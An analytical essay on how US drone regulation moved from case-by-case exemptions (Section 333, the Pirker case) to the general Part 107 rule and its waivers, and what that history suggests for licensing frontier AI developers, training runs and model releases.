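# What the path from drone exemptions to general rules suggests for licensing frontier AI

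## How permission works in aviation and what an AI licence would be

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the US, including drones. In 2012 Congress told it to bring drones into the national airspace, a process that the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes as "phased, incremental". From 2014 the FAA approved commercial drone operators case by case. In 2016 it replaced most of these approvals with a general rule for low-risk flights and kept case-by-case permission for riskier ones. Its rule for routine long-distance drone flights was still under review on 3 December 2026.

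Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers have proposed that developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should also need a government licence, and some cite aviation as a model. The history of drone regulation is relevant to those proposals because the FAA began with individual permissions and moved towards general rules. Comparing the two fields requires some legal terms that have more precise meanings in aviation than in the AI debate.

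### The default prohibition

US aviation law rests on a default prohibition, meaning a law that forbids an activity unless the regulator permits it. Its core is the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption*, whose main clauses go back to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Under these clauses, no one may operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate for that aircraft, serve as an airman (a pilot, for instance) without an airman certificate, or run an airline without an operating certificate. Violating a term of a certificate is unlawful too, so its conditions still bind the holder after it is granted. The U.S. Code (2014) also requires an aircraft to be registered before anyone operates it, with some exceptions.

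The FAA writes the standards that aircraft must meet to be certified. Under the U.S. Code's *General requirements*, it must set minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft, and rules on details such as reserve fuel and the working hours of airline staff. A drone counts as an aircraft, so a camera drone flown for money is by default subject to the same ban on uncertified aircraft as a passenger jet.

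The FAA may exempt someone from a requirement of a regulation if it finds the exemption to be in the public interest. This power doesn't extend to the airworthiness requirement, which is in the statute, and the statute's exemption clause covers only foreign aircraft and their crews. Congress filled this gap for drones with Section 333 of a 2012 act, the provision behind the first commercial drone exemptions.

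### One wedding and the permissions it needs

Suppose a couple hires a photographer to film their wedding after dark with a four-pound drone and wants pictures from directly above the guests.

In 2015 she needed an exemption to fly a drone commercially. An exemption releases one applicant from specified rules, subject to conditions. She would have petitioned the FAA, which would have assessed her particular plans, and a competitor would have had to file a separate petition.

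The FAA changed that in 2016 with Part 107, its general rule for drones under 55 pounds. A general rule lets anyone who meets its terms act without individual approval. eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the terms. The photographer must be at least 16 and pass a knowledge test to earn a remote pilot certificate, and she must refresh that knowledge every 24 months. She must register the drone, keep it in sight and stay below 400 feet in most places. If the venue is in controlled airspace near an airport, she needs authorisation from air traffic control. The drone ordinarily needs no airworthiness certificate. The general rule therefore still requires an individual permission, the pilot's certificate, but the FAA does not review her plans for the evening.

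Under the original Part 107, a pilot needed a waiver to fly at night. A waiver is permission to depart from a rule, and the FAA can waive only the provisions that Part 107 lists as waivable. In January 2021 the agency amended the rule. The photographer may now take off after dark if she has done her test or training since 6 April 2021 and the drone carries a flashing anti-collision light visible for three statute miles. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers Issued* records that the agency cancelled all night waivers on 17 May 2021 because the rule now covered what they had allowed.

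Flying over the guests is harder. Part 107 forbids flight above people unless they are taking part in the operation or under cover, or the drone fits one of four categories. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* counts even a brief pass above an outstretched arm as flight over a person. Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds, about a seventh of her drone's weight. For Category 2, the manufacturer or modifier must show that a strike would injure a person less severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy. A rigid four-pound weight reaches that energy after falling two feet nine inches, so a drone of this size qualifies only if its structure or an added device softens the impact. The FAA must also accept a declaration that the drone complies.

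If the agency considers the guests an "open-air assembly", which it decides case by case, hovering above them under Category 2 also requires Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts the drone's identity and location during flight. Category 3 allows a harder impact, up to 25 foot-pounds, but not flight over open-air assemblies. Category 4 requires an airworthiness certificate, which the general rule had spared the photographer.

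If her drone fits no category, she can apply for a waiver of the rule on flight over people, but not of the pilot certificate or registration requirements. She has to describe the flight, its hazards and her precautions, including the drone's dimensions and the training of anyone helping her. The FAA can grant the waiver only if it finds that the flight would be safe under the waiver's terms, and it may add limits of its own. It aims to decide within 90 days.

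Registration only records an owner, operator, developer or product in an official list, without any judgement of safety. The FAA learns from it who owns a drone, but not whether the drone has a cracked rotor.

"Licence" has the least settled meaning of these terms. As Biber and Ruhl (2016) point out in *The Permit Power Revisited*, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, defines it to include a certificate, an approval, a registration, a membership, a statutory exemption "or other form of permission". By that definition nearly everything the photographer holds is a licence. The other terms also vary between agencies. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, calls relief a waiver where Congress expressly authorised it and an exemption where the authority is only implied. On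 that usage the FAA's exemptions would be waivers. In the AI debate a licence usually means, more narrowly, a permission that a regulator grants to a named applicant after judging the case and that the applicant needs before going ahead.

### When individual permission suits, and when a general rule does

Law professors Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum from general permits, under which an activity is "permitted until prohibited", to specific permits, under which it is "prohibited until permitted". Part 107 works much like a general permit, and a Part 107 waiver works much like a specific one.

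The choice between general and specific permits affects when the agency does its work. To issue a general permit, it must first make findings about likely harm and take public comment, but each new user then adds little work. With specific permits, it can postpone those findings, but it needs staff and procedures to repeat the assessment for every applicant. Individual applications have some value because they help the agency learn who is doing what and find violators. They also impose fixed costs, which burden small firms most and favour firms that already hold a permit.

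Biber and Ruhl base their advice mainly on how much harm an activity risks and how much one instance of it differs from the next. They recommend general permits when both are low, specific permits when both are high, and something in between in mixed cases. They also list seven considerations that can shift the choice towards a general permit, such as a disproportionate burden on small businesses or political resistance to the whole scheme, but warn against relying on any one of them alone, especially politics. A light drone filming an empty field in daylight risks little harm, and such flights differ little from one another. Hovering over a crowd risks more harm, and the danger varies more because it depends on the crowd, the site and the machine.

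An agency can also move from individual exemptions to general rules as it learns. ACUS recommended that agencies consider revising a regulation after approving many similar waivers or exemptions from it, and the FAA's change to its night-flight rule fits that advice.

### What an AI licence could attach to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models gain their abilities through training, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust a vast number of numerical values, called weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper on public safety, uses the term in its title. It was written by academics and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others.

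Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier models as those trained with the most compute so far (the number of calculations used in training) that may also pose significant risks to national security. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on this number. Such a threshold is attractive because a government can know the figure before a model exists, whereas the model's abilities often become clear only after training or even release. But Belfield concedes that the case for such schemes would weaken if better algorithms made scale less important, and Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the period of ever larger initial training runs was already ending.

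A licence could attach to the developer, the training run, the release of a model or a particular use. A developer licence is closest to an airline's operating certificate. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build "sophisticated general purpose AI models" (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want frontier statutes to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

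Regulation can impose duties on developers without requiring a licence, though. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would scale audits, incident reports and risk-management duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A 2026 proposal on the legal site Lawfare would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts.

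A licence on the training run would come before the model exists. Belfield describes how it could grow out of lighter duties. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Eventually regulators might have to approve the run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds a means of enforcement. Special computing hardware would carry out a very large run only with a cryptographic licence, issued by an authority after an audit. The licence could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by declining to renew it.

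At release, the regulator has a finished model to test. Release can mean publishing the weights, so that anyone can run and alter a copy, or offering access through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Under what Belfield calls release gate regulation, officials would use independent tests to decide whether to allow release, and could first require more testing, further training or stronger safeguards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining gates on training, weight release and API access, partly modelled on FAA certification. Developers would have to make their safety case for release before starting development.

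In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays from Reuters that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. No text was public at the time. Under the bill as described, a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in, which in Biber and Ruhl's terms is "permitted until prohibited" and so falls short of a licence. Actual practice is less clear. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria, at a time when three states had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

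Licensing by use would regulate particular uses of a model, such as its installation in an air traffic control system, rather than the model itself. Corrigan and colleagues prefer to rely on existing agencies, at least in the near term, because those agencies know their industries and a new one would take years to staff. In their aviation case study, they found that the FAA's current powers generally cover AI in air traffic control and on board aircraft, with gaps in areas such as software assurance and testing. They accept that some general-purpose chatbots may not fall under any particular agency.

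*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies another limit. If AI agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would respond to each one under a use-based regime, but the developer of the underlying model might face no consequences. The paper also notes that many use-based regimes act before any harm occurs.

Part 107 certifies the pilot and permits certain types of flight, mostly without certifying the drone. Several of the frontier AI proposals focus instead on the model or its developer.

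### The question, and why drones

The history of drone regulation can help show whether it works to start with individual permissions and move to general rules, and what that sequence requires. Drones are an informative case because they were a cheap, fast-changing technology regulated by an agency designed for other aircraft. The FAA employs more than 14,000 air traffic controllers to handle over 45,000 flights on an average day, according to Corrigan and colleagues, and the prohibitions it enforces date from an era of crewed aircraft. It then had to regulate camera drones that one person could buy and launch from a lawn.

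There are serious reasons to doubt that the FAA's experience with drones would transfer to frontier AI. A falling drone can hurt only the people beneath it, but a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and nobody can recall published weights the way the FAA can ground an aircraft. The FAA also started with a default prohibition that it could relax and decades of practice in judging whether aircraft are safe, while a regulator of frontier AI would start with little of either.

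## From a near-ban to individual exemptions, 2007 to 2016

Hobbyists flew remote-controlled aircraft in the US for decades with almost no federal rules. In 1981 the FAA published an advisory circular that asked them to stay below 400 feet, keep away from schools and hospitals, and notify the airport when flying within three miles of one. Compliance was voluntary. By 2007 some operators were treating the circular as permission for commercial flights, and the FAA decided to stop them.

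The FAA did so with a two-page policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), which said nobody could fly a drone in US airspace "without specific authority". Government bodies could apply for a certificate of waiver or authorisation (COA), an air traffic approval for particular operations. Hobbyists could rely on the 1981 circular, but businesses needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was certifying civil drones only as experimental aircraft, for purposes such as research and crew training, and nobody may fly an experimental drone for pay. It had issued five of these certificates. A photographer who wanted to sell pictures taken from a drone therefore had no approval to apply for.

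Pilots of crewed aircraft had wanted limits of this kind. In *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported that it had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace, and warned its members of a potential "three-dimensional minefield". The FAA was already studying a more lightly regulated category for small, slow vehicles flown within the operator's sight, and thought these might not need an airworthiness certificate. Part 107 opened roughly that category to businesses nine years later.

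In the meantime the agency enforced the policy by sending cease-and-desist letters to companies and individuals who flew drones for business. The recipients included photographers, estate agents, journalists and universities.

### The Pirker case

Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, forced a test of the FAA's authority. On 17 October 2011 he flew a foam flying wing with a camera around the University of Virginia for an agency paying him for pictures of the campus and its medical centre. The model weighed about four and a half pounds and sold for $130. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. It proposed a $10,000 penalty in April 2012 and ordered him to pay in June 2013.

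The FAA charged him under section 91.13(a), which forbids operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly so as to endanger life or property. It did not formally rely on the 2007 policy, but it noted in its complaint that he was being paid. According to the *Respondent's Reply Brief* (2014) from his law firm, Kramer Levin, the investigator's report copied the policy almost word for word and left a blank where the violated regulations should have been.

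Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears challenges to FAA penalties. In the first decision, the NTSB's *Decisional Order* (2014), administrative law judge Patrick Geraghty dismissed the case on 6 March 2014. He took the FAA's allegations as true for the purposes of the motion, but found that no enforceable rule applied. The FAA had asked model flyers to comply voluntarily, which he considered incompatible with its claim that mandatory rules had bound them all along. He added that if every flying object were an aircraft, the FAA could pursue someone for throwing a paper plane. He also rejected the 2007 notice as a basis for enforcement, because it was either a policy statement, which does not bind the public, or an attempt to make a rule without first publishing the proposal that the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

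The FAA appealed to the full board. Its *Administrator's Appeal Brief* (2014) relied on the statute, which defines an aircraft as any "contrivance" made or used for flight, with no exception for models. The FAA said that it usually sought voluntary compliance first, but that this was not a promise never to enforce. It acknowledged that this was its first legal action against a drone operator for breaking a regulation, but argued that an agency may use an individual case to show how an existing rule applies to a new problem.

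Pirker's lawyers replied that if a foam model was an aircraft, all the rules for aircraft applied to it, and many of them made no sense for a model. Crewed aircraft must generally stay at least 500 feet up, while the FAA was asking models to stay below 400, so a model had no lawful altitude. Pilots must also make sure before take-off that everyone on board knows how to fasten a seat belt, though a model carries no one. The NTSB must investigate civil aircraft accidents, yet it had left model crashes, including a fatal one in Brooklyn in 2013, to the local police. The lawyers also produced a 2001 FAA memorandum in which a manager had concluded that federal aviation regulations did not apply to the radio-controlled blimps and aircraft that one company wanted to use for commercial photography.

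The NTSB reversed the judge on 17 November 2014. Its *Opinion and Order* (2014) called the definitions of aircraft "as broad as they are clear" and held that they cover any device used for flight, with or without a crew. The board gave the 2001 memorandum little weight, partly because its author did not appear to have formal responsibility for enforcement. It returned the case to the judge for a hearing on whether the flight had been reckless, and did not decide whether the 2007 ban on business flights was binding.

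That omission mattered less than it might seem, because once a drone counted as an aircraft, the default prohibition covered it. A business flying one without an airworthiness certificate was breaking an act of Congress, whatever the status of the notice. The seat-belt problem also remained, since the FAA had won the right to apply its rules to drones but had written many of them for aeroplanes with cabins, fuel tanks and people on board. A business could fly lawfully only if the government first exempted it from the rules it could not follow.

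Pirker and the FAA settled the case on 16 January 2015. Thompson Coburn's *FAA settles trail-blazing drone case for $1,100* (2015) reports that Pirker agreed to pay $1,100 and admitted nothing. In a statement carried by Vision Systems Design's *UAV roundup 1/30*, his company claimed that the dispute had "even spurred the regulators" to open new routes to approval. The timing is consistent with this, since the first commercial exemptions came six months after the judge ruled against the FAA, but Congress had authorised them two years before that ruling.

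### A ban built on fear?

Ravich (2018) argues in *Grounding Innovation* that the FAA acted on "ephemeral fears rather than data" and imposed restraints on a useful technology that were "tantamount to a de facto ban". He wants commercial drones to be a "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may use a new technology unless those who favour restrictions can justify them. Under his approach, the government would broadly allow commercial flights and deal with careless or malicious operators case by case, after the fact. He also criticises the FAA for delay. Congress had told it to integrate drones into US airspace by 30 September 2015, and it missed the deadline by almost a year. Law-abiding firms waited in the meantime, while less scrupulous ones flew anyway and took the business.

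Ravich was general counsel of the drone company PrecisionHawk when it won one of the first US commercial authorisations. His phrase "all drone operations" overstates the ban, because hobbyists and government agencies could still fly. His first example of fearful regulation, a Virginia moratorium on police drones, was a state law rather than an FAA action.

Kramer Levin supplied some of the missing data. Assuming that 320,000 model flyers each flew ten times a month, the firm estimated more than a billion model flights in the US since 1981, and it knew of only two reported deaths. It argued that the FAA had ignored recreational accidents that injured people and then, because he was being paid, pursued a man who had injured nobody. Law & Liberty's *Will the FAA Prevent Drones from Getting off the Ground?* makes a similar complaint about poor targeting and proposes experiments instead, in which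 the FAA would publish a schedule of fines for crashes and let insured operators fly in certain areas. Firms that faced the full cost of their mistakes would have reason to work out good safety practices, and the FAA could compare the results with those of its own rules.

In reply, the FAA pointed to where drones fly. In *FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS Movie and TV Production*, its administrator, Michael Huerta, said the agency was introducing drones "incrementally" because it had to fit them into the busiest and most complex airspace in the world. In the Pirker appeal, its lawyers said the drone flown in Virginia might have caused a car accident, struck a pedestrian or hit the rotor of a helicopter using the heliport. As for the focus on payment, an FAA director had told a member of Congress in 2009 that aviation rules generally hold non-recreational flying to higher standards. Congress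 made much the same distinction in 2012, when it barred the FAA from writing new rules for hobby models that met certain criteria, though the agency could still act against hobbyists who endangered other aircraft.

The critics are right that payment was a poor way to sort flights by risk. A drone photographing a roof for an estate agent is no more likely to fall than the same drone photographing it for fun. Their argument from hobbyists' safety record is less persuasive. The FAA had asked hobbyists to keep away from populated areas, whereas commercial customers often want pictures of streets, buildings and events, so the hobby record is weak evidence about the flights businesses had in mind. Both sides had little hard evidence. As late as 2016 the FAA did not know what would happen if an aircraft engine sucked in a small drone.

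The Pirker case is also relevant to the proposal to punish after the fact. The case took 39 months from flight to settlement, the penalty shrank by 89 per cent, and nobody ever ruled on whether the flight was reckless. Much of that delay came from the dispute over whether any rule applied, which a clear statute could have prevented. A regime that allows everything and punishes harm afterwards still needs rules clear enough to enforce.

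### What Section 333 allowed

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule for small drones. Section 333 of the act gave businesses an interim route by letting the Secretary of Transportation approve some drones before that rule was ready.

According to the FAA's website, the Secretary had to make two decisions. The first was whether a drone would endanger other airspace users or the public, or threaten national security. The Secretary had to consider its size, weight, speed and capabilities, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator would keep it in sight. If the drone posed no such danger, the Secretary could then decide that it needed no airworthiness certificate, a requirement the FAA could not waive under its ordinary exemption power.

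An applicant still needed an exemption from the FAA's own regulations, which the agency could grant under its ordinary powers. To get one, the applicant had to show that the flights would not adversely affect safety, or would be at least as safe as flights under those rules. The operator then needed a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization (COA) from the FAA's air traffic branch.

The FAA still could not waive the requirement to hold a pilot certificate. It explained in a later grant that the requirement was set by statute, and that neither Section 333 nor its exemption power allowed it to waive it. Because no certificate for drone pilots existed yet, a photographer with years of drone experience had to qualify on crewed aircraft before doing paid work with a drone.

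### The first film companies

The first approvals came on 25 September 2014, 31 months after the act took effect. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions* (2014) names six film and television companies, whose requests the Motion Picture Association of America had coordinated. The FAA asked a seventh company for more information. Forty requests from other businesses were already waiting.

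The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2014) to one of the six, Astraeus Aerial, shows how much work a single approval took. Astraeus wanted to fly an eight-rotor drone of its own design, weighing less than 55 pounds, over closed film sets. It asked for relief from one whole part of the regulations and 14 separate sections. Many were the sort of rule that Pirker's lawyers had mocked. One requires certain aircraft to carry the word "experimental" near the cabin entrance, in letters at least two inches high. Another requires enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes beyond the planned landing, which would have limited the battery-powered drone to flights of about ten minutes. The FAA considered each item in turn, granting at least partial relief from eight and deciding that the drone did not need relief from the other seven.

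The agency judged a drone's safety by comparing it with what it would replace. Film crews were already using helicopters that could weigh 6,000 pounds or more, with people and fuel on board, and often flew them close to actors. A drone weighing under 55 pounds and carrying no fuel or crew would do less damage in a crash. This comparison made the case for film sets fairly easy, but it would have helped much less with a use such as parcel delivery, where a drone might replace a van.

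The pilot's qualifications caused the most argument. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted drone pilots to hold a commercial certificate because they were flying for pay. The FAA compared the syllabuses for private and commercial certificates line by line, found that they covered the same fundamentals, and concluded that extra experience in crewed aircraft would not help much on a film set. It accepted a private certificate but also required 25 hours of experience with rotor drones, including five on the model in use. Astraeus would test its own pilots because the FAA had no practical test standards for drones.

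The company also wanted to film at night. The FAA refused because it found the "safety case" insufficient. Astraeus had described how it would light the set, but had not shown that the pilot could keep track of the drone and see obstacles and other aircraft under those lights. The agency invited the company to apply for an amendment with more data. It also prohibited flights from moving vehicles, which the company had not discussed.

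Under the other conditions, the drone had to stay below 400 feet, within the pilot's sight and at least 500 feet from anyone not involved in the production, although the FAA could reduce that distance to 200 feet. It also had to give way to crewed aircraft. Astraeus had to arrange a notice to other pilots two to three days before filming. Associations of crop-dusting and hang-gliding pilots had requested such a notice in their public comments, which were among 86 submitted.

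Two commenters asked how the FAA would monitor the flights. The agency replied that it expected operators to comply and that its local offices would be responsible for oversight. Other commenters said that a general rule would suit drones better than exemptions. The FAA answered that exemptions were an interim measure while it worked on such a rule.

### From 34 approvals a month to 314

Demand soon overwhelmed this method. Early reviews took as long as 215 days, against an internal goal of 120, according to the main account of what followed, the Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016).

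In 2015 the FAA switched to what it called summary grants. Contractors used a checklist to see whether each petition was complete and whether it explained which rules the applicant wanted relief from and why the flights would be safe. If the proposed flights closely resembled ones the FAA had already approved, the applicant received a standard exemption based on a template. These flights were usually in daylight, below 400 feet, within sight, and away from people and airports. FAA staff gave each exemption a final review, and a senior official signed it.

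The FAA came to rely on earlier decisions instead of fresh analysis. In one grant, it justified relief from four maintenance and inspection rules by noting only that it had given the same relief to another company, Aeryon Labs. The conditions also became standard. Later grants set the same 87-knot speed limit and 400-foot ceiling in numbered lists, and one also required a visual observer, a second person who watches the drone, on every flight.

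Approvals rose from 34 in March 2015 to 314 in May and passed 5,500 by mid-2016. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 in all. The holders include an electricity company, the Nez Perce Tribe and many individuals who filmed houses for estate agents.

By this stage the FAA was in effect applying a general rule case by case. Nearly everyone who promised to meet the same terms received the same permission, but each had to file a petition and wait.

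### What nobody checked

The audit found that the FAA did not verify, before or after approval, that operators met the conditions of their exemptions or understood them. It relied on what applicants wrote. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although his exemption required him to stay at least five nautical miles away unless he had a formal agreement. He told the FAA that he had not read and understood the exemption. Another operator told an FAA office about a planned film shoot that its exemption did not cover, was told it should not go ahead, and filmed anyway.

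The FAA also did not keep track of where exemption holders were flying. It recorded only the mailing address on each petition, which often belonged to the lawyer who filed it. Holders could generally fly anywhere in the country away from airports, and the auditors found one who had flown in 12 places across six states within a month. The FAA did not notify the local offices that were supposed to oversee these flights when it approved an operator in their area, and the offices could not search the online list of exemptions by postcode. In most cases they heard about flights in advance only from film crews, who had to submit a plan of activities that inspectors did not have to review.

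The FAA did have information on actual flights, because every exemption holder who flew had to send a monthly report with the aircraft, the location and any incidents. These reports went to the air traffic branch, which did not routinely analyse them and passed them to the safety inspectors only on request. For four months one operator's reports showed that he was flying at night and without a registration number on his drone, both in breach of his exemption. An inspector found out only when a complaint led him to ask for the reports.

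These examples don't show how common violations were. The auditors visited four of the FAA's 77 district offices, chosen for their high drone activity, and did not estimate a rate of non-compliance. The FAA accepted all six of their recommendations, which included periodic inspections and sharing data with local offices. It considered small drones low-risk and had not made planned inspections a priority.

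The new speed explains only part of this. The Astraeus approval took four months, yet it also left the company to test its own pilots and included little monitoring beyond the expectation that the company would comply. The slow process did examine the applicant's plans closely, and the FAA made Astraeus rewrite its maintenance procedures. Summary grants gave up most of that scrutiny. Neither process included a visit to check whether the operator was doing what its documents described, and that gap was much larger with 5,500 holders than with six.

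### The arithmetic of the queue

Even at the faster pace, the FAA fell behind. According to *A New Regime* (Bell 2016), an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, more than 7,000 petitions and amendment requests were still waiting when the FAA released Part 107 in June 2016. That was more than it had approved since the programme began. At 314 a month, clearing 7,000 would take about 22 months, if nobody else applied.

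The FAA probably approved exemptions a little faster than 314 a month. At that rate, it would have granted about 4,400 in fourteen months, so reaching a total above 5,500 would have required more than 1,000 approvals by the end of May 2015. Even at 400 a month, the FAA would have needed 17 or 18 months to clear the queue.

Renewals would have made the problem worse. Bell notes that exemptions usually expired after two years, so with 5,500 holders, an average of about 230 would have come up for renewal each month. If a renewal took as much work as a new petition, the FAA would have had only about 85 of its 314 monthly decisions left for new applicants, and clearing the queue would have taken nearly seven years. Renewals were probably quicker than that. Still, when individual permissions expire, the work of renewing them grows in proportion to the number of holders, and the FAA expected drone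 sales, including recreational ones, to grow from 1.9 million in 2016 to 4.3 million in 2020.

Amendments added to the load. Astraeus needed one merely to add new aircraft to its exemption.

### What the rule-writers took from the exemptions

Part 107 kept some of the standard exemption conditions and dropped others:

| Matter | Typical exemption | Part 107 in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Certificate for crewed aircraft | New remote pilot certificate, with a knowledge test |
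| Airworthiness certificate | None, after a finding about the drone | None |
| Height | Up to 400 feet | Up to 400 feet in most places |
| Speed | Up to 87 knots | Up to 87 knots |
| Bystanders | At least 500 feet away | No fixed distance, but no flight over them |
| Landowner's consent | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Visual observer | Necessary | Optional |
| Night flight | Prohibited | Prohibited without a waiver |
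| Flight over actors on a closed set | Allowed for holders with film exemptions | Prohibited without a waiver |

The new pilot certificate was the largest change, and the exemptions seem to have helped bring it about. In the Astraeus grant, the FAA had already concluded that skill with the particular drone was the "overriding safety factor" and that further experience in crewed aircraft added little. It still required a private pilot certificate because the statute required some certificate and because private pilots undergo security screening. The FAA could not exempt anyone from the statute, but it could create a certificate designed for drones through a new rule, and it did so in Part 107.

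The knowledge test also addressed an audit finding that exemption holders, whom nobody had tested, claimed not to understand their conditions. Under Part 107, every certified pilot had to show some understanding of the rules before flying. But the test couldn't show where people flew or whether they complied, and the auditors expected inspectors to face similar difficulties under the new rule.

It is harder to credit the exemptions with the rest. The idea of a category for small, slow drones flown within the operator's sight goes back at least to the 2007 notice. In autumn 2014, when the FAA had granted only six exemptions, it already planned to publish a proposed rule for small drones by the end of the year, so the first draft can't have owed much to experience with them. By the final version, the FAA had 21 months of exemptions to draw on, but it had not systematically analysed the holders'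 reports. When it relaxed conditions, the reason was not necessarily that flights had gone well. In March 2016 it raised the ceiling in its standard air traffic authorisation from 200 to 400 feet. According to the audit, it did this to remove a contradiction with the exemptions, which already allowed 400.

The FAA clearly learned from the petitions how many businesses wanted to fly drones, how similar most of their plans were, and which of its old rules made no sense for drones. The monthly reports might have shown where incidents occurred and which conditions prevented them, which would have helped the FAA decide whether to keep the 500-foot buffer. Part 107 dropped both the buffer and the monthly reporting requirement.

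Under the new rule, holders could keep using their existing exemptions until they expired. Bell pointed out that film companies had good reason to do so, since Part 107 would have required them to get a waiver before flying over their own actors. The FAA sorted the pending petitions into three tiers and said it would notify applicants of their status. Drones heavier than 55 pounds still needed individual exemptions, and in 2018 Congress replaced Section 333 with Section 44807, which continued to allow such exemptions.

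## The general rule and its waivers, 2016 to 2021

Part 107 took effect on 29 August 2016, allowing businesses to fly small drones without first asking the FAA for permission for the job. Riskier flights still needed individual permission, now through a waiver. Over the next five years, the FAA came to allow some of those flights under general rules too.

### What the rule requires

The FAA published the final rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), after receiving more than 4,600 public comments. It covers only flights of a single light drone in daylight, near a pilot who can see it and not over bystanders.

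The 55-pound limit includes cargo. The drone may go above 400 feet only within 400 feet of a structure, so a pilot can inspect a tall mast all the way to the top. The pilot needs three miles of visibility and must give way to all other aircraft. The original ban on night flight made an exception for the half-hour before sunrise and the half-hour after sunset if the drone carried an anti-collision light.

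Either the pilot or a visual observer must keep the drone in view, and it must always be close enough for the pilot to see with no aid other than glasses. An observer can therefore watch the drone while the pilot looks at a screen, but having one doesn't allow the drone to fly farther away.

These limits serve much of the same purpose as an airworthiness certificate does for other aircraft. The FAA relies on the drone being light, close to the pilot and away from bystanders, and on the pilot's inspection before each flight, rather than judging whether the drone is well built.

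Qualifying as a pilot became much cheaper. The FAA put the out-of-pocket cost at $150, less than for any other certificate that allows non-recreational flying. Applicants must pass the knowledge test and undergo security vetting, but they do not have to show that they can fly. Someone without a certificate may operate the drone under a certified pilot's direct supervision.

Pilots must report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or at least $500 of property damage. The FAA no longer receives the monthly reports that exemption holders had sent, so it hears only about flights that go badly, and only if the pilot complies.

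### Moving across from an exemption

Exemption holders could switch to Part 107 at once instead of waiting for their exemptions to expire. Their pilots already held certificates for crewed aircraft. Those who had completed a flight review in the past 24 months could take an online FAA course instead of the knowledge test and receive a temporary drone certificate when they applied. Newcomers had to pass the test and wait for vetting, and the FAA expected to issue their temporary certificates within ten business days.

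### How a waiver works

The FAA's 2015 proposal had asked the public whether the final rule should include waivers. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations wanted instead a single system that could handle every size of drone from the start. Google, Amazon and the Small Business Administration's advocacy office worried that rules would lag behind the technology. The FAA decided to issue the rule for low-risk flights immediately and add waivers as a "bridging mechanism" for technologies that later rules had yet to cover. It also accepted that a location can itself reduce risk, as with a remote ski resort that may have few people or aircraft nearby.

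Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver* reproduces the current list alongside the FAA's reasoning. The FAA can waive the rules on:

- flying from a moving vehicle or aircraft
- the anti-collision light at night and in twilight (before 2021, the daylight rule itself)
- keeping the drone in sight, and using a visual observer
- flying several drones at once
- giving way to other aircraft
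- flying over people or, since 2021, over moving vehicles
- controlled airspace
- speed, height, visibility and distance from clouds

However, the FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule, or the rule on flying from a moving vehicle, for a business that carries other people's property for pay. Long-distance parcel delivery therefore needs a different legal route.

An applicant must describe the flight, its hazards and the precautions, and supply data where necessary. The FAA expects more evidence for a large departure from the rule over a busy city than for a small one over empty country.

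The legal test for a waiver is whether the flight "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's terms. Google had suggested requiring applicants to show that their flights were as safe as those within Part 107's normal limits. The FAA instead chose wording similar to its standard for crewed aircraft. Its later guidance is still close to Google's proposal, because it describes the conditions the FAA adds to waivers as a way to make flights as safe as ordinary Part 107 operations.

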